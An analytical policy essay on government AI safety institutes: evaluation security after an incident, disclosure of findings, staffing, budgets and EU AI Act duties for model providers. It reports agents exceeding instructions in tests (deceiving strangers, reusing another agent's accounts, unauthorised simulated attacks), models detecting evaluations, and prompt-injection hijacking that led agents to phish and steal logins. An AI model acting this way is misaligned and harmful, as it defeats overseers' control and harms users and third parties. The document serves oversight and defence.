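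On 1 October, about two months after the incident, UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most evaluation activity could resume. The institute said it had made the three changes it promised in August, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre:

- **Internet access.** Staff must now justify giving agents internet access, which used to be the default in cyber ranges. Network controls limit what the agents can reach.
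- **Monitoring.** Software watches evaluations as they run and can flag or block actions outside the task. In July, the institute had depended on general security monitoring that nobody had designed for this purpose.
- **Test design.** Designers assume that a capable model may try to exceed its instructions, and they limit in advance what it could do. They also check that each task has a solution by the intended route.

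The third change is probably the easiest to make, and it would have removed one cause of the July incident. The first involves a harder trade-off, because an agent with restricted internet access has fewer tools than a real attacker. Its score may therefore be too low, and the model may detect from the restrictions that it is in a test. UK AISI can partly avoid this with simulated websites and people, as it did in the test of unsanctioned supply-chain attacks that it published three days before the update. But that test showed that a model may detect signs of the simulation.

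Real-time monitoring is less of a compromise because agents can keep more of their freedom while someone is ready to stop them. But it has to work quickly, since a message to a stranger can do harm as soon as it arrives, and an alert that staff read an hour later may be too late.

OpenAI has chosen a stricter rule for training. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its systems, and monitors all internal models that use tools because it no longer trusts sandboxes alone. A government institute can't easily copy the whole approach because it must find out what a model could do with the internet access customers will give it.

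### Official guidance in October 2026

On 12 October, UK AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which sets out the technical practices it thinks developers most urgently need and how it will work with industry on them. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, describes it as guidance on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate their models.

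Looking at training as well as release makes sense after the summer's incidents. A test shortly before launch can't prevent harm from a model its developer has already been running internally for months. UK AISI had also warned in August that capable agents could cause harm inside research settings even if nobody set out to misuse them.

Four days later, CAISSI and two American security agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the three bodies advise organisations to expect AI agents to frequently find and exploit configuration mistakes. They also recommend assessing the risks before each training run or evaluation, having leaders decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and having a way to shut agents down quickly.

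The American document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's explicit or implicit limits. A definition that covered only explicit limits might have excluded the July incident, because UK AISI never told its agents not to deceive strangers. The later agents' reuse of another agent's accounts is harder to classify. The document treats an action as instructed if an "adversarial source" directed it, and it isn't clear whether a message from a fellow agent counts.

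## What happens to the results

An institute that can't compel companies depends on others to act on its findings. It usually tells the developer first, in private. Some results later reach the public, other parts of government or the head of government.

### Private reports to developers

When testers get past a model's safeguards, they tell the developer how they did it, and the developer decides how to respond. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the British science department's annual report for 2025–26, write that UK AISI found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. That count doesn't show how serious the vulnerabilities were or how many the developers fixed.

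The companies have described some cases in more detail. In September 2025, OpenAI wrote that CAISI had found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a browser and other software for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent could take over the computer it was working on and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had seen the product early but carried out this attack on the released version, so some customers had already been using the product with the flaws.

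Anthropic published a similar account that month. Testers from the British and American institutes had attacked several versions of the filters that stop its Claude models from helping with weapons. One universal jailbreak disguised harmful conversations so well that Anthropic redesigned the filters instead of just blocking that attack.

The companies chose which cases to publish, and they are unlikely to disclose a finding they ignored. Still, both admitted specific, fairly embarrassing weaknesses, so I see little reason to doubt that the fixes were real.

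These fixes all concern safeguards or security, probably because those are easier to change than a model's abilities. A developer can retrain a filter in days but can't easily remove a model's skill at hacking without making it worse at programming. If an institute finds a dangerous ability, the developer's main options are to strengthen the safeguards, limit who gets the model or delay its release.

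There seems to be no clear public case of a developer delaying or cancelling a release because of an institute's result. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026, but Wiggin's *Government publishes open letter to businesses* lists UK AISI among the selected users given access under that restriction, so the institute's tests don't explain why Anthropic imposed it. On 30 November, Dario Amodei said Anthropic would delay the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to strengthen its safety. The Associated Press story carried by WSOC-TV does not connect the delay to any institute's test.

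The lack of public cases is weak evidence that institutes never affect when models are released. If a company postpones a launch by a week to fix a jailbreak, neither the company nor the institute has a duty to announce the delay.

### What the public learns

UK AISI publishes much less than it finds. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 models, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The AISI report doesn't name the models, so readers can't use it to choose between products.

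Evaluators have good reason to keep a working jailbreak secret, at least until the developer has fixed it. They have less reason to withhold a model's score, because an attacker gains little from knowing how often the model finishes a simulated attack.

Voluntary access gives developers influence over what institutes publish, even where they have no formal right to block publication. An institute may worry that if it embarrasses a company, it will lose access to that company's next model.

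In November 2026, the private evaluator METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and Anthropic redacted parts of it (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The MP Liam Byrne later complained to the prime minister that Anthropic had redacted "a lot of the evidence" from an evaluator's publication, apparently this report (Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The redactions show that a company may let testers see material it won't show the public, so an institute that insisted on publishing everything might learn less.

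Publishing test results can be useful even if it doesn't change the model. After UK AISI tested Mythos Preview in April, two ministers sent British companies an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). It warned that new models could do hacking work that used to require rare expertise, and cited the institute's finding that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model. The ministers told company boards to treat cybersecurity as a priority of their own, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. The letter alerted potential victims while access to the model was still limited, but it isn't evidence that any company improved its defences.

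### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI publishes its results for Chinese models more readily. It does not need their developers' cooperation when the models are open.

Its evaluation of DeepSeek, published on 30 September 2025, compared three of the company's models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, which covered ability, cost, security and political content. These were the main results:

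| Subject | CAISI's finding |
|---|---|
| Ability | The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cyber tasks |
| Cost | One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance |
| Hijacking | Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions |
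| Jailbreaking | DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, against 8% for the American models |
| Political content | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives |

The hijacking result matters most to ordinary users. In a hijacking, someone hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email, and the agent obeys them instead of its user. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details. The ratio of 12 doesn't show how common hijacking was, because a rise from 1% to 12% would give the same ratio as a rise from 5% to 60%.

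The jailbreaking gap matters less in practice than its size suggests. A criminal who downloads an open model can retrain it to stop refusing, so stronger refusals would have delayed them only a little. Stronger refusals would do more good in a product that a company runs for its customers.

CAISI has orders to promote American AI, which could bias its evaluations of rivals, mainly through its choice of tests and comparisons rather than through invented scores. The cost result, for example, is based on one well-chosen American model and doesn't show that American models are cheaper in general. CAISI also tested for the Chinese Communist Party's narratives but not for claims favoured by Washington. Commerce Secretary Lutnick then presented the evaluation as proof that American AI dominated and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous, but a comparison of seven models can't support such broad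 claims.

DeepSeek's models are open, which partly guards against bias. A university or another country's institute can run the same models and check the scores, which is impossible for most of the American models CAISI tests in private. Others could expose fabricated scores, so the large security gaps are probably real. But readers can't tell whether CAISI found comparable weaknesses in unreleased American models, because it does not publish those results in the same way. CAISI could show that it treats both sides alike by publishing the same security tests for every major model after release, whatever its country of origin.

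CAISI can't ban a foreign model, so its evaluation of DeepSeek has an effect only if companies, agencies or allied governments change which models they use. DeepSeek already had many users by the time of the evaluation, and its downloads had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

### The letter to the British prime minister

The most prominent use of an institute's work so far began with a four-page letter to Andy Burnham, who became Britain's prime minister in July 2026. UK AISI's directors signed the letter, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), on 29 November. The next day, the government published it and Burnham read parts of it to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister.

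The letter's subject is the use of AI to build better AI. If people eventually had no part in this work, the process would become what researchers call recursive self-improvement, in which each system designs a more capable successor. The passages that Burnham quoted, which appear in the Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), make claims of different strength:

- AI companies already use AI to build their next models, and there is evidence that this speeds up development.
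- It is "highly uncertain" how far this will go, including whether AI could do the work without people.
- On the current course, AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The directors believe this but "remain highly uncertain".

They are more definite about safety methods. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes them as finding "no reliable evidence" that current techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. This means that nobody has produced such evidence, not that the techniques will fail, so it is easier to defend than a forecast.

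Much of the evidence for acceleration comes from the companies. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post about the letter, reports that, according to OpenAI, its average researcher now directs almost six eight-hour days of ag work per working day, up from half a day at the start of the year. This figure doesn't measure how much of that work is useful. Anthropic says AI leads 26% of its research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

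METR provides a partly independent check. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably caused most of the acceleration. Because that interval runs from a modest change to a dramatic one, the estimate supports the direction of change the letter describes better than it supports any particular timetable.

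On the same day, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a background paper with more caveats. *Technical primer* points out that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that progress could slow down as well as speed up. Inc. Russia lists shortages of computing power and training data, and models' difficulty interpreting ambiguous results, among the factors that could slow it.

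The letter also gives a reason to act before the uncertainty is resolved. According to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, the directors warned that signs of recursive self-improvement might appear only after it had started. I find this more persuasive than the acceleration figures, since companies increasingly use new models internally before outsiders can test them. But "could" covers a very wide range of probabilities, and the passages Burnham quoted don't narrow it.

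Some press reports made the letter sound firmer than it was. The Straits Times reported the institute as saying that recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". But the committee's transcript shows that those were Burnham's own words, spoken between two passages he was quoting.

Burnham responded by announcing a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four principles he wants other governments to accept: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. He also asked UK AISI to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Britain will seek agreement on a "Manchester Compact" when it leads the G20 in 2027.

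He did not announce a law requiring developers to accept tests or delay a release. The institute's planned standards would also be voluntary, according to Inc. Russia.

The letter was not the only reason for this response. Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, and he spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the date on the directors' letter. He told MPs that his conversations with the companies had also shaped his position. The letter probably gave him official grounds for a change he was already preparing. Providing those grounds is still a substantial effect for a technical body, and close to the institute's original purpose of preventing surprise.

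### Does testing without a veto lend approval?

An institute's testing can make a model look safer even if the institute refuses to call any model safe. People may hear that government experts tested a model before its launch and assume the experts were satisfied. But the institute may have found serious problems, had too little time to look for them, or been unable to check the developer's fixes, as happened with GPT-5.5.

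British ministers and officials have encouraged this assumption, perhaps unintentionally. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI had received Mythos and Fable before their release and that the models "were used to identify risks in advance". In the reply, recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister did not say what the testers had found.

Something similar happened in September, after the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld a model from the institute. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* quotes a Cabinet Office spokesperson, who replied that UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release the previous week but gave no results. Later that month, the institute published its finding that Astra sometimes carried out unauthorised attacks in simulation.

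The objection is therefore right about how people use the fact that a model was tested. That isn't a reason for the institutes to stop testing, because their private reports have led to real fixes. A less drastic remedy is a short public statement at each launch, covering which version the institute tested, for how long, with what access, and whether serious problems remained. An institute could do this without publishing any attack methods.

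Giving officials a veto might even make the false reassurance worse, because the public would have more reason to think they had approved any model they didn't block. Some of that confidence would be misplaced, since tests can often miss a model's abilities.

Defenders of the voluntary system add that a veto would stop developers from being candid, because an honest answer could prevent a launch. But Burnham told MPs that people in the companies had said intervention was needed, and Amodei has argued for a power to block dangerous models. Supporting such a power in general is easier than accepting it for one's own product, so these statements only partly address the concern.

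Companies' candour also matters less if the law can require disclosure. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating there. Such a rule could require developers to give testers specified records and respond to their findings in writing, without letting the testers stop a launch. Companies could still volunteer more than the minimum. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) goes further and proposes UK AISI as the regulator because it already has the expertise. The same body would then hold candid conversations with companies and have the power to punish them. A separate regulator could act on the institute's findings and leave its staff to concentrate on testing.

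## Staff, money and tools

Running a frontier model through a test is fairly cheap. Even on UK AISI's hardest cyber range, a typical attack cost only a few hundred dollars. But staff spent months building the range, and they still have to read the transcripts. Specialists' pay is therefore probably the main cost of testing, and AI developers want to hire the same people.

### How UK AISI hires and pays its staff

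By March 2026, UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff, according to the annual report of its parent department, DSIT (2026). A June 2026 job advertisement, the AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*, gives a total of about 200 people, including policy, operations and national security staff.

Two people lead the institute as equals. DSIT offered between £100,000 and £162,500 for the director, who runs policy, national security and operations. The chief research officer runs the science, and DSIT offered at least £230,000 for that role, plus a pension contribution of almost £67,000, according to the AI Security Institute's job advert *Chief Research Officer*. It offered less, up to £174,000, for the director general in charge of all its AI and emerging technology work, according to Civil Service World's *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*. Ordinary policy jobs at the institute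 pay much less. The AI Security Institute's *Strategy Lead* advertised one at £54,415.

DSIT has extended its pay scale for scientists, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the institute still pays less than the private sector. To compete for recruits, it advertises early access to models and the chance to influence policy.

Slow hiring was another obstacle. AI specialists expect to go from application to starting work in about a week, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The Commission regulates civil service hiring and normally requires open competition for each post. After the institute approached it in 2024, the Commission began approving classes of appointment in advance. This let the institute hire a small number of specialists without a competition, as long as the roles and interviews met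 agreed conditions. The Commission monitors these appointments and publishes the more senior ones. It later raised the number allowed and offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

But these appointments are temporary. Ministers can bring in specialists without competition for up to two years to meet an urgent need, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Civil Servants* (2025). The advertised commitment for the chief research officer is only one year, compared with three for the director, and neither is binding. Short appointments probably attract people who would never join the civil service permanently, but the institute has to keep replacing them.

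The directorship has also changed hands quickly. Oliver Ilott, a former director, became DSIT's interim director general for AI in August 2025. His successor, Beaumont (2025), wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that he had joined only a few months earlier. DSIT advertised the post again in June 2026, and Henry de Zoete was director by that autumn.

Nationality rules and security vetting shrink the pool of candidates further. DSIT told applicants for chief research officer that it might be able to appoint people who did not meet the usual nationality requirements, but that this could take longer. Everyone still needs vetting, and an institute that tests models for weapons knowledge can't easily relax that rule, even though many of the best researchers have spent their careers in several countries.

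### Losses at the American centre

CAISI has had more trouble keeping its leaders. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director, then replaced him while he was still completing his entry paperwork and training. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes no reason beyond the department's wish to go in another direction. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* cites a Washington Post report that officials had asked Burns to resign.

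His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and then worked at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. Fall resigned in July after three months, Axios reported. The Commerce Department then made Arvind Raman acting director, according to ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026). Raman had been sworn in as head of NIST, the centre's parent agency, on 30 June.

The Associated Press story carried by ABC News says that other staff have also left, but gives no number. It also says that the centre stopped publishing its reports on particular AI systems, and that Congress began asking why in August. The cause might be a staff shortage, the lack of a permanent director, or a decision to keep the results secret.

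NIST as a whole was short of staff in 2025. Its main research account had 2,675 posts that year but the equivalent of 2,218 full-time staff, according to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. For 2026 it had only 2,450 posts. These totals cover everything from fire research to quantum physics, so they don't show how many people the centre lost.

American pay is also less flexible. In 2025 the normal federal pay scale stopped at about $195,000 in Washington. UK AISI's chief research officer earns at least $299,000, about 50% more, at an illustrative rate of $1.30 to the pound. IFP, an American think tank, notes that special hiring rules let the centre exceed the normal federal limit and says the centre will need to do so for senior researchers.

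Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that the centre should recruit talented people for "tours of duty", FedScoop reports. This resembles the British system of temporary appointments. It would work better with stable leadership, since researchers who plan to stay for two years may not want to join if the centre will have no director for the first year.

### What governments pay

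Congress gave the American centre $10 million a year for fiscal years 2024 to 2026. IFP puts the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million, because it also had a $10 million government loan spread over two years. The administration asked for $28 million for 2027, according to *NIST Budget Update* by NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026). The table shows these and other budgets in US dollars a year.

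| Institute and period | US dollars a year | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, fiscal 2024 to 2026 | $10 million | Appropriated by Congress | FedScoop |
| US, fiscal 2026, with loan | About $15 million | Appropriation plus half of a two-year loan | IFP |
| US, fiscal 2027 | $28 million | Requested by the administration | Gates and Szakal |
| US, under the House bill to give the centre a legal basis | $20 million | Proposed | FedScoop |
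| UK, 2026 | About $80 million | Calculated from AP's statement that the US body gets one-eighth as much | ABC News |
| Canada, five years from 2024 | About $7 million | Announced as CA$50 million in total | Canadian government |

The Canadian figure is based on an exchange rate of CA$1.40 to the US dollar and equal spending each year. All the amounts are budgets, plans or proposals, not actual spending.

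IFP gives the 2027 request as $27 million instead of $28 million, probably because it left out an adjustment for inflation. NIST's budget submission splits a $17 million increase for all its AI work into $16.1 million for new activities and $0.9 million for inflation.

The 2027 request would more than double the centre's funding but cut other programmes whose specialists could help it. NIST's biotechnology work would lose $20.4 million and its cybersecurity and privacy work $4.5 million, though each would keep the same number of posts. IFP suggests that NIST could also move money from its laboratories to the centre without waiting for Congress. The laboratories would then lose that money on top of the proposed cuts.

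Members of Congress have asked for more money. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) urges appropriators to fund NIST's AI work fully and notes that the centre received only $10 million of the $55 million for that work the year before. Representative Jay Obernolte thinks the centre needs close to $100 million a year. He proposed that amount in an amendment to his bill in June 2026, but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need.

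IFP has made the most detailed estimate of the centre's costs. It costed the tasks that the AI Action Plan and Commerce Secretary Lutnick gave the centre, consulted evaluation organisations and compared its staffing estimates with those of UK AISI. It estimates that a limited version, which could run basic tests but would have little time for industry or foreign partners, would cost $26 million a year, and that a version able to do all the tasks would cost $84 million a year.

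The larger budget would pay for an organisation about the size of UK AISI. IFP puts the full cost of an employee at about $350,000, then adds 10% for overheads. It adds another 10% of the result for contracts and grants, and 8% for computing. If n is the number of staff, the budget is:

n × $350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18

A budget of $84 million therefore pays for about 185 people, and $10 million pays for about 22. These figures are rough because IFP uses the same rate for senior researchers and office staff.

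The $84 million may be too low, because IFP assumes the centre can build most of its tests early, use them for many years and then move the engineers to other work. But two models solved UK AISI's hardest cyber range the first time the institute used it, so it will need engineers to build harder ones for as long as models keep improving.

IFP also calculates that the US would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of the government's total budget. This comparison isn't very useful, because testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one. The list of tasks is a better guide, and on that basis $10 million is far too little.

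OpenAI has also urged policymakers to give the centre more money, AP reports. Congress should be more careful about letting companies provide that money. IFP supports the EPIC Act, a bill that would create a non-profit foundation through which companies and charities could pay for projects at NIST, including fellowships. Fellowships would help with recruitment, but a tester whose salary came from a developer would have a conflict of interest. The foundation could avoid this by refusing developers' money for any post involved in testing.

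### Computers and secret knowledge

The computing power an institute needs depends on whether the model it tests is closed or open. A closed model usually runs on the developer's own servers, so the institute mainly has to run the simulated network used in the test and pay for the tokens. To test an open model in private, the institute has to run the model itself on large numbers of specialised chips. It also needs these chips to retrain a model or study its inner workings.

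Under IFP's assumptions, the $84 million centre would have about $5.7 million a year for computing. That would pay for roughly 13,000 attacks on UK AISI's hardest range at $429 each, the median cost for GPT-6 Astra. The centre might still run short of money for computing, because testers would have to repeat many experiments to find the best scaffold, and running large open models would use part of the same budget.

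Britain's DSIT launched the national supercomputer Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol in July 2025, and the government has confirmed up to £750 million for another in Edinburgh, according to a written answer in Hansard. These machines serve many researchers, so their cost isn't part of UK AISI's budget. They matter more to the institute if developers limit access to closed models, because it could still use the machines to study open ones.

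Classified information is harder to get than computing power. IFP expects the Energy Department and the Department of Homeland Security to help write tests for chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive threats, so the centre would not have to hire its own weapons specialists. It also wants the centre to work with intelligence agencies to study how other countries are using AI. Both kinds of work need secure rooms, secure computers and people with security clearance.

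UK AISI's director leads its work with the national security agencies. The institute is also a partner in the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which according to Sims started with £8.22 million of public money. The laboratory's other partners include the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, the National Cyber Security Centre, the Defence Ministry's science laboratory and several universities. Testing frontier models is not the laboratory's main job, but its work on cyber resilience means it can supply knowledge about attackers.

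An agency with the right knowledge still needs access to the model. IFP reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects American power grids and other essential systems, still did not have access to Anthropic's Mythos model weeks after its release. An institute can help by giving specialists from several agencies one place to test a model, so that each agency doesn't have to negotiate with the developer separately.

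### Inspect as a shared tool

A new institute can use UK AISI's Inspect instead of writing its own testing software. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use it, including some in the US. UK AISI has also released its engineering playbook.

Sharing Inspect saves money and makes it easier for one institute to repeat another's test, because both can use the same tasks, scaffold and scoring rules. It also helps with recruitment, since someone who has used Inspect at a non-profit can join an institute without learning a new system. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Inspect could become the standard tool for companies and governments if Britain keeps paying for it.

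An error in a shared tool such as Inspect could affect results in several countries at once, just as a single fault at the test supplier Irregular affected several developers. But anyone can read Inspect's code, so outsiders are more likely to find errors in it than in a private tool. Models might also learn to recognise Inspect's typical prompts and file layouts, which would make them better at telling when they are being tested. Institutes can address this by changing how tasks look to the model while keeping the same underlying software.

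Inspect also doesn't replace staff, who still have to design the test and work out whether a strange step in the log matters. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI agents, told AP in a story carried by the Argentine newspaper La Nación that testers who check only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake along the way.

### Building tests or buying them

Institutes already buy some of this work. UK AISI built its hardest range with the security company SpecterOps, and the American centre has a partnership with Scale AI on chemistry questions. Contractors can start quickly and cover subjects where an institute has no experts. They can also pay market salaries, so a government that can't hire a specialist directly may be able to buy a few months of that person's time.

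Many of these companies also work for developers. A contractor that relies on OpenAI for most of its income has a reason not to help a government embarrass OpenAI. It might also reuse test questions in its work for a developer, which would ruin the test even if nobody intended to cheat.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want UK AISI to help build a private market for AI assurance, the business of checking AI systems for clients. The institute would set requirements for sensitive work, such as testing models used in power stations. The UK Accreditation Service would then certify companies that met them, and government departments could hire from a list of those companies. An £11 million government fund already supports new assurance technology.

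The best reason to give testing companies public contracts is that they would then have income that doesn't come from developers. The economic case is weaker than it looks. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a government calculation that the British assurance industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030, and say it already employs 12,500 people. But assurance includes checks on many kinds of ordinary business software, so these figures are little help in estimating how many companies could test a frontier model for weapons risks.

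A certified market would also create new conflicts of interest for the institute, because it would write the requirements, maintain the software that many companies use and perhaps buy their services. Leaving certification to the accreditation service would partly solve this. The institute would still need enough staff to write good requirements, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri themselves warn against overstretching its technical team.

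Contracts make most sense for work that the institute can check. It can inspect a simulated network or try out a set of questions before using it, but it is much harder to check whether a contractor tried hard enough to draw out a model's abilities. Institutes should therefore do that work themselves when the result could affect a release. They should also choose which threats to test and decide what the results mean. IFP's model fits this division fairly well, since it sets aside only 10% for contracts and grants and leaves most general ability tests to industry.

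Grants are useful for longer-term research. UK AISI's Alignment Project, which funds work on making AI systems behave as intended, has awarded more than £27 million to over 60 teams, an average of roughly £450,000. A separate £5 million Challenge Fund offered up to £200,000 per project, enough for at least 25 projects, according to SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather the institute did not become a research funder, because grants take up staff time. Their concern is reasonable, but some of this research may produce tests the institute would otherwise have to invent itself.

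### Moving between institutes and developers

The AI Security Institute advertises that its staff include senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Former employees of a developer know how it trains its models, which records it keeps and where its tests are likely to be weak. A government that refused to hire them would rule out most of the people who have worked on frontier models.

But they may also own shares in a former employer, have close friends there or want to go back. Temporary appointments make wanting to go back a bigger problem, because a tester whose contract ends next year might avoid angering a developer that could offer a job. The prospect of a job can also encourage testers to be thorough, since finding a flaw that the developer missed is a good way to impress it. A tester who owns shares in the developer could directly lose money if their report delays a launch.

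Existing safeguards partly cover conflicts of interest. American law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own financial interests, although agencies can grant waivers. In Britain, the Civil Service Commission checks whether UK AISI hires fairly, not whether its testers have a stake in the results.

An institute could make its staff sell shares in AI developers and bar them from testing a recent employer's models. It could also adopt the cooling-off periods that Brundage and colleagues propose for private auditors, so that staff can't join a company straight after testing its models. This would make recruitment harder, because most of these people could already earn more elsewhere. Paying staff during the waiting period would help, and would cost little compared with the damage a compromised test could do.

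Conflict-of-interest rules are easier to apply in a large institute. UK AISI can take a former OpenAI researcher off a test of an OpenAI model and still have dozens of technical staff to choose from. If the American centre has only a couple of dozen people, the person with the conflict may also be the only one who knows how to run the test.

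## What the EU AI Act requires of model providers

The EU AI Act gives developers legal duties, whereas AI safety institutes rely on developers' goodwill. The strictest duties apply to the most capable models. The company tests its own model and must be able to show the AI Office how it did so, but the Act doesn't require a government test or official approval before a release.

The duties of companies that provide general-purpose AI models are in Articles 51 to 56 of the Act. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 with a law known as the Digital Omnibus, which hardly changed these duties. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment, to December 2027 or August 2028.

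### Which companies and models the Act covers

A provider is a company that develops a general-purpose AI model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission says that releasing a model for free can count as placing it on the market, and that an employer who buys its staff licences for an existing model is not a provider. Companies based outside the EU are providers if they offer their models in the EU.

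The Act defines a general-purpose model by the wide range of tasks it can perform. Because this definition is hard to apply to a particular model, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a numerical test. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (calculations such as multiplying two numbers) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset takes roughly that much computation, so the test covers models far less advanced than the leading ones.

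The number is only a guide, because a model above it may be too specialised to qualify and one below it may be general enough. The European Commission's *General FAQ* points out that the guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so companies have good reason to follow them.

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it changes the model significantly. The guidelines set the threshold at one third of the computation used to train the original. A bank that fine-tunes a chatbot on its own documents will use far less than that. A company that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the new training data.

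### What every provider owes

Every provider has the same basic duties, apart from an exemption for some open models. The table lists the duties in Article 53 and the requirement in Article 54 that foreign providers appoint a representative.

| Duty | Who benefits | Applies to exempt open models? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation, including test results | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | No |
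| Explain the model's abilities and limits | Companies that build products on it | No |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Rights holders | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | The public | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | The AI Office and national authorities | No |

The technical documentation, which is not public, covers the model's design, its training and testing, and the computing power and energy it used. The copyright policy must include a way to identify and respect rights holders' decisions to opt out of having their work mined for data. Companies must use the AI Office's template for the training summary.

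The representative must check that the provider has met its duties and keep the documentation available for ten years, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act. The representative must resign and tell the AI Office why if it has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules.

To qualify for the open-source exemption, a provider has to let people use, change and redistribute the model, and publish its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. The Commission adds that the provider can't charge for the model. The exemption covers documentation duties, which makes sense because anyone can examine an open model. But published weights don't reveal what the developer trained the model on, so the copyright and training-summary duties remain. The exemption doesn't apply to models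 that present systemic risk.

### The systemic-risk class

Systemic risk means large-scale harm that can arise from the most capable general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the law as amended, a model is classified as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

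A common rule of thumb estimates this computation (C) from the number of parameters (N) and the number of training tokens (D):

C ≈ 6 × N × D

For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and another four to work out how to correct the weights. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly below the 10²⁵ threshold. It would exceed the threshold if trained on more than about 16.7 trillion tokens.

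Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and N then counts only the active ones. For example, training a model with a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, on 20 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10²⁴ operations. That is below the threshold, even though the model is ten times the size of the one in the first example.

The guidelines also let providers estimate training compute from the hardware they use. Suppose a company trains a model on 5,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second but average 40% of that speed in practice. Together, the chips perform 2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and reach the threshold after about 58 days.

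Providers also have to count the computation used to generate artificial training data, unless the data is publicly accessible. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter. If a 400-billion-parameter model generated 5 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens in the first example, and the company kept them private, this would add 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The total would rise from 9 × 10²⁴ to 1.3 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. However, the company wouldn't have to count the computation used to train the larger model.

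### Notification, rebuttal and designation

A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission once its model passes the training compute threshold or the provider knows that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate the total compute before a large training run starts. The AI Office can therefore learn about a model months before its release.

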